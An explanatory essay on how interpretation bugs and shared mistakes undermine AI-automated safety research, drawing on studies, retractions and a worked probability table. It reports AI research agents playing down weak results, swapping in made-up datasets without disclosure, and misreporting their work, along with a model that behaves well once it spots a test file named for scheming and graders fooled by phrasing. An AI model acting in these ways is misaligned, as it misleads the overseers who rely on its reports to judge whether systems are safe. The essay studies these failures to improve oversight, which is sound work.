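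The fourth project, on AI safety, produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for AI-written research. The paper tested whether a model gives more varied answers to jailbreaks than to ordinary prompts, and found that a detector based on this idea missed 85–98% of the jailbreaks. The agent's code at first ignored a field containing the context for each prompt. Without that field, some prompts may have lacked the part that made them harmful, in which case the score would have described a different set of requests. People also had to point out meaningless outputs and statistically weak results that the agents had played down in their draft. One of the three AI reviewers gave the paper its highest score and found no significant weaknesses.

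### A test with a known ceiling

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used a known-answer test to look for hidden faults in two automated research systems. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that the systems couldn't have seen it before, and secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 30% reversed, even a perfect solution would score only about 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test answers.

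They found no sign of that. One run scored 71% against a ceiling of 70%, because the system had tested itself on only part of the data. The one-point excess could easily be luck, since the standard error on 1,000 questions, for example, would be about 1.4 points. Another run scored 66% on a dataset the system had made up. That score was below the ceiling, so it didn't look suspicious, and the researchers found the problem by reading the code. Neither paper mentioned what the system had done, so readers would have thought the scores came from the full benchmark.

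Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to judge whether a project contained one of several faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The logs and code help because a reader can't learn about a substituted dataset from a paper that doesn't mention it, and that is still true even though both research systems are now old.

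### A sign error and machine-checked proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026), the company also corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours.

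Three out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only errors found within a day. The way the error spread is more informative, because the three manuscripts looked like separate results but depended on the same step, as Chang's five protein papers did. The correction took a day here, compared with five years for Chang's papers, partly because a mathematician can check a sign by following the argument, without having to find an old questionnaire.

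Mathematicians can also have a computer check a proof. Lean, a widely used program for this, accepts a proof only if every step follows logically, so it rejects a proof with a sign error in the middle. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August 2026, each with a Lean certificate.

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement means what the paper says in English. Suppose an old AI model gives 20 harmful answers and a new one gives 35, and someone tries to prove that the number hasn't changed by writing 20 − 35 = 0. If they have declared the numbers as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so the proof is correct even though the English conclusion is false.

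A person can usually guard against this by reading the formal statement and its definitions, which tend to be much shorter than the proof. Someone other than the author should do this check. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model that found the August results also translated them into Lean. A model that misunderstood a problem could repeat the misunderstanding in the formal version. The risk is modest for a well-known problem, since many mathematicians know what the statement should be.

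Formal proof helps less with safety experiments, because it can establish that a program subtracts 1 from every arm number but not that a nurse used arm 1 for the treatment.

### Why agents' mistakes may be harder to find

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It describes a hypothetical company that uses each generation of AI to help judge whether the next one is safe to release.

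Bowkis and colleagues begin their argument by distinguishing crisp tasks, which have a clear right answer (such as whether a program runs), from fuzzy tasks, which don't. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically wrong. They put two parts of safety research in this last group: deciding what a test result implies about how a model will behave in real use, and combining many imperfect studies into one estimate of risk.

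This argument applies only partly to interpretation bugs. The question of whether 1 means "harmful" has a definite answer, which anyone with the right record can check. But someone first has to suspect a mistake, and that often takes fuzzy judgement, such as deciding whether a result is too good for a model of that kind.

The paper gives several reasons why agents' errors may be harder to find than people's. One is that developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. For example, hurried raters of GPT-2's summaries rewarded copying. The study of models that learn to mislead people is weaker evidence because it used shortened stories.

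Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent saves a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test sees the name. The model then behaves well, and the test measures how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. A reviewer who checked only the statistics would find nothing wrong.

Another reason is that copies of one model share weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. The experiments offer some indirect support. When Anthropic didn't give its nine agents different starting points, they all quickly settled on similar ideas. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, as did 95% of those for power seeking. These results don't show whether the agents share bugs as well as ideas, and people in one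 field also copy one another. But agents that choose the same method will probably make many of the same assumptions about the data.

Finally, agents can produce more work than people have time to read, and future agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research is full of errors too. Most sciences can tolerate these errors because later work exposes them, but they think a company might not get a second chance after releasing a sufficiently dangerous system. This argument is less convincing for today's models, whose failures are often easy to spot, as they acknowledge. They also offer reasons rather than measurements. Nobody has yet planted comparable errors in research by people and by agents and compared how many of them reviewers catch.

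### One bug in ten results

In the paper's hypothetical example, ten studies by agents each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, together they are much weaker evidence than they seem. A shared interpretation bug has the same effect, and its size is easy to calculate.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and is tested in ten studies. A safe model would pass every study, while a dangerous one would pass each study 20% of the time. If the studies are independent, a dangerous model has about a one in ten million chance (0.2¹⁰) of passing all ten.

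Suppose all ten use the same grading code, and there is a 2% chance that this code gives the grader only the opening lines of each answer. With that bug, every model passes. A dangerous model therefore passes all n studies with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2ⁿ, which stays above 2% however many studies are run. The table shows the chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed every study.

| Studies passed | Independent studies | 2% chance of a shared bug |
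|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 46 | 1 in 43 |
| 2 | 1 in 226 | 1 in 153 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,126 | 1 in 324 |
| 5 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 444 |
| 10 | 1 in 88 million | 1 in 451 |

The possible bug in the shared grader barely affects the risk when there is only one study, but with ten studies it makes the risk nearly 200,000 times as high as an estimate that assumes the studies are independent. Adding a hundred more studies with the same grader would leave the risk at about 1 in 451. Adding one study that is no better than the others but uses a separate grader would cut it to about 1 in 2,250.

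These figures depend on the 2%, which is invented, but any realistic value would put a similar lower limit on the risk. If the chance of a shared bug were 0.1%, the risk after ten studies would be about 1 in 9,000, still far higher than 1 in 88 million.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine closely. This would make a shared grader easier to spot, but it wouldn't help if the new studies used the same grader and the people examining them didn't check its input.

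### Can a benchmark replace human judgement?

Chen and colleagues answer the argument directly by calling their kind of research "comparatively safe to automate", because whether a method works is determined by an objective benchmark and not by a fallible person. This is a good reply to the worry about fuzzy judgement, since an agent can't raise its benchmark score by writing a persuasive paper.

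People choose the benchmark, write its labels and decide how to grade it, so the benchmark can contain an interpretation bug. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. That is enough to expose a complete reversal, but if 1% of the labels were wrong, 25 examples would have only a 22% chance of including a mislabeled one.

The scoring method also protects against reversed labels, because a drop on any benchmark makes the overall score zero. Suppose three benchmarks measure deception and one has reversed labels. Making the model more honest lowers its score on the reversed benchmark, and making it less honest lowers its scores on the other two. The agents would therefore make no progress, and somebody would probably investigate. This protection fails if the same faulty code grades all three benchmarks, because all three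 are then reversed and the agents can steadily make the model more deceptive.

The held-out benchmark is meant to catch such problems, and for most behaviours it comes from a different dataset. For power seeking and privacy, however, it is another part of a dataset the agents were already optimising for, so an error in building that dataset could affect both parts. Since the trained models also did better in the Petri conversations, a complete reversal in the published results is very unlikely.

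A subtler and more worrying fault can occur in the benchmarks that use a language model as the grader instead of fixed rules. The grader may accept more bad answers after training, as the human readers did in the RLHF study. Suppose a model is honest in 40% of its answers and the grader passes all of those. If training changes only the phrasing, so that the grader passes 60% of the dishonest answers instead of 10%, the score rises from 46% to 76%. By the benchmark formula above, the method has closed 56% of the gap, although the model is no more honest than before.

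Agents that try 150 methods and keep the highest-scoring one are quite likely to find such a weakness if one exists, even without trying to cheat. A held-out test with a different kind of grader should reveal it. Petri is less independent than it looks because Claude Sonnet 4.6 held and judged the conversations, the agents and their monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and both models come from Anthropic and may share blind spots.

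Objective scoring makes automation safer by removing one source of error, but it makes the remaining ones more important. A person who misreads a benchmark gets one wrong result, while agents can turn the same mistake into a training method that other people then use. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% on alignment in Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. If companies adopt this approach, an error in the grader could affect how the next model behaves.

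### Cheaper checks

Agents also make many checks against interpretation bugs much cheaper. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, auditing 1,500 papers at 13 eight-hour days each, or 156,000 hours in total, would cost $23.4 million with people and $624,000 with agents. This assumes that agents need as many hours as people and do the work equally well, which nobody has established. Running new experiments would add to the cost, since Anthropic's April agents cost $22 an hour including model training.

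At these prices, a team could afford to have every analysis written from scratch several times. It could plant known effects in hundreds of test files, or swap the labels in some of them to measure how often its reviewers notice. It could also have an agent read every transcript instead of a few dozen. In some tests, AI reviewers now catch most of the known errors, and access to logs and code should help them find faults that don't show in the paper.

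Each of these checks still has a step that the agent that wrote the original analysis shouldn't do. The table is based on judgement from the cases so far, since no experiment has compared these arrangements.

| Check | What agents make cheap | What needs a person or a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Reimplementation | Writing the analysis again from the codebook | Comparing the codebook with the original records |
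| Planted tests | Making many files with known effects | Writing down the right answer without seeing the code |
| Reading transcripts | Checking every answer and verdict | Labelling a sample without seeing the grader's verdicts |
| Machine-checked proof | Writing and checking the proof | Reading the statement and its definitions |
| Combining studies | Listing shared code, data and graders | Judging how much the studies add up to |

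A person often has to check the codebook, because the records may exist only on paper or in somebody's memory. A different model may be enough for the planted tests. Models from different companies probably share fewer mistakes than copies of one model, but they learn from much of the same text, and Otterson's comparison of critics from two companies was too fragile to show how much this matters. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent in charge caught all five known misreports by agents running on the same model, so a second check by the same model can also be useful, at least when the error is a false report and not a shared misunderstanding.

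Showing people only the cases where two models disagree saves time, but it hides the errors that both models make. Suppose two graders read 10,000 answers, of which 500 are harmful. Each grader misses 50, including 40 that both miss. If neither grader flags a safe answer as harmful, they disagree about 20 answers, and a person who reads those will find 20 harmful ones. The other 40 are among the 9,540 answers that both graders call safe. The person would have to read about 700 of those, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 40.
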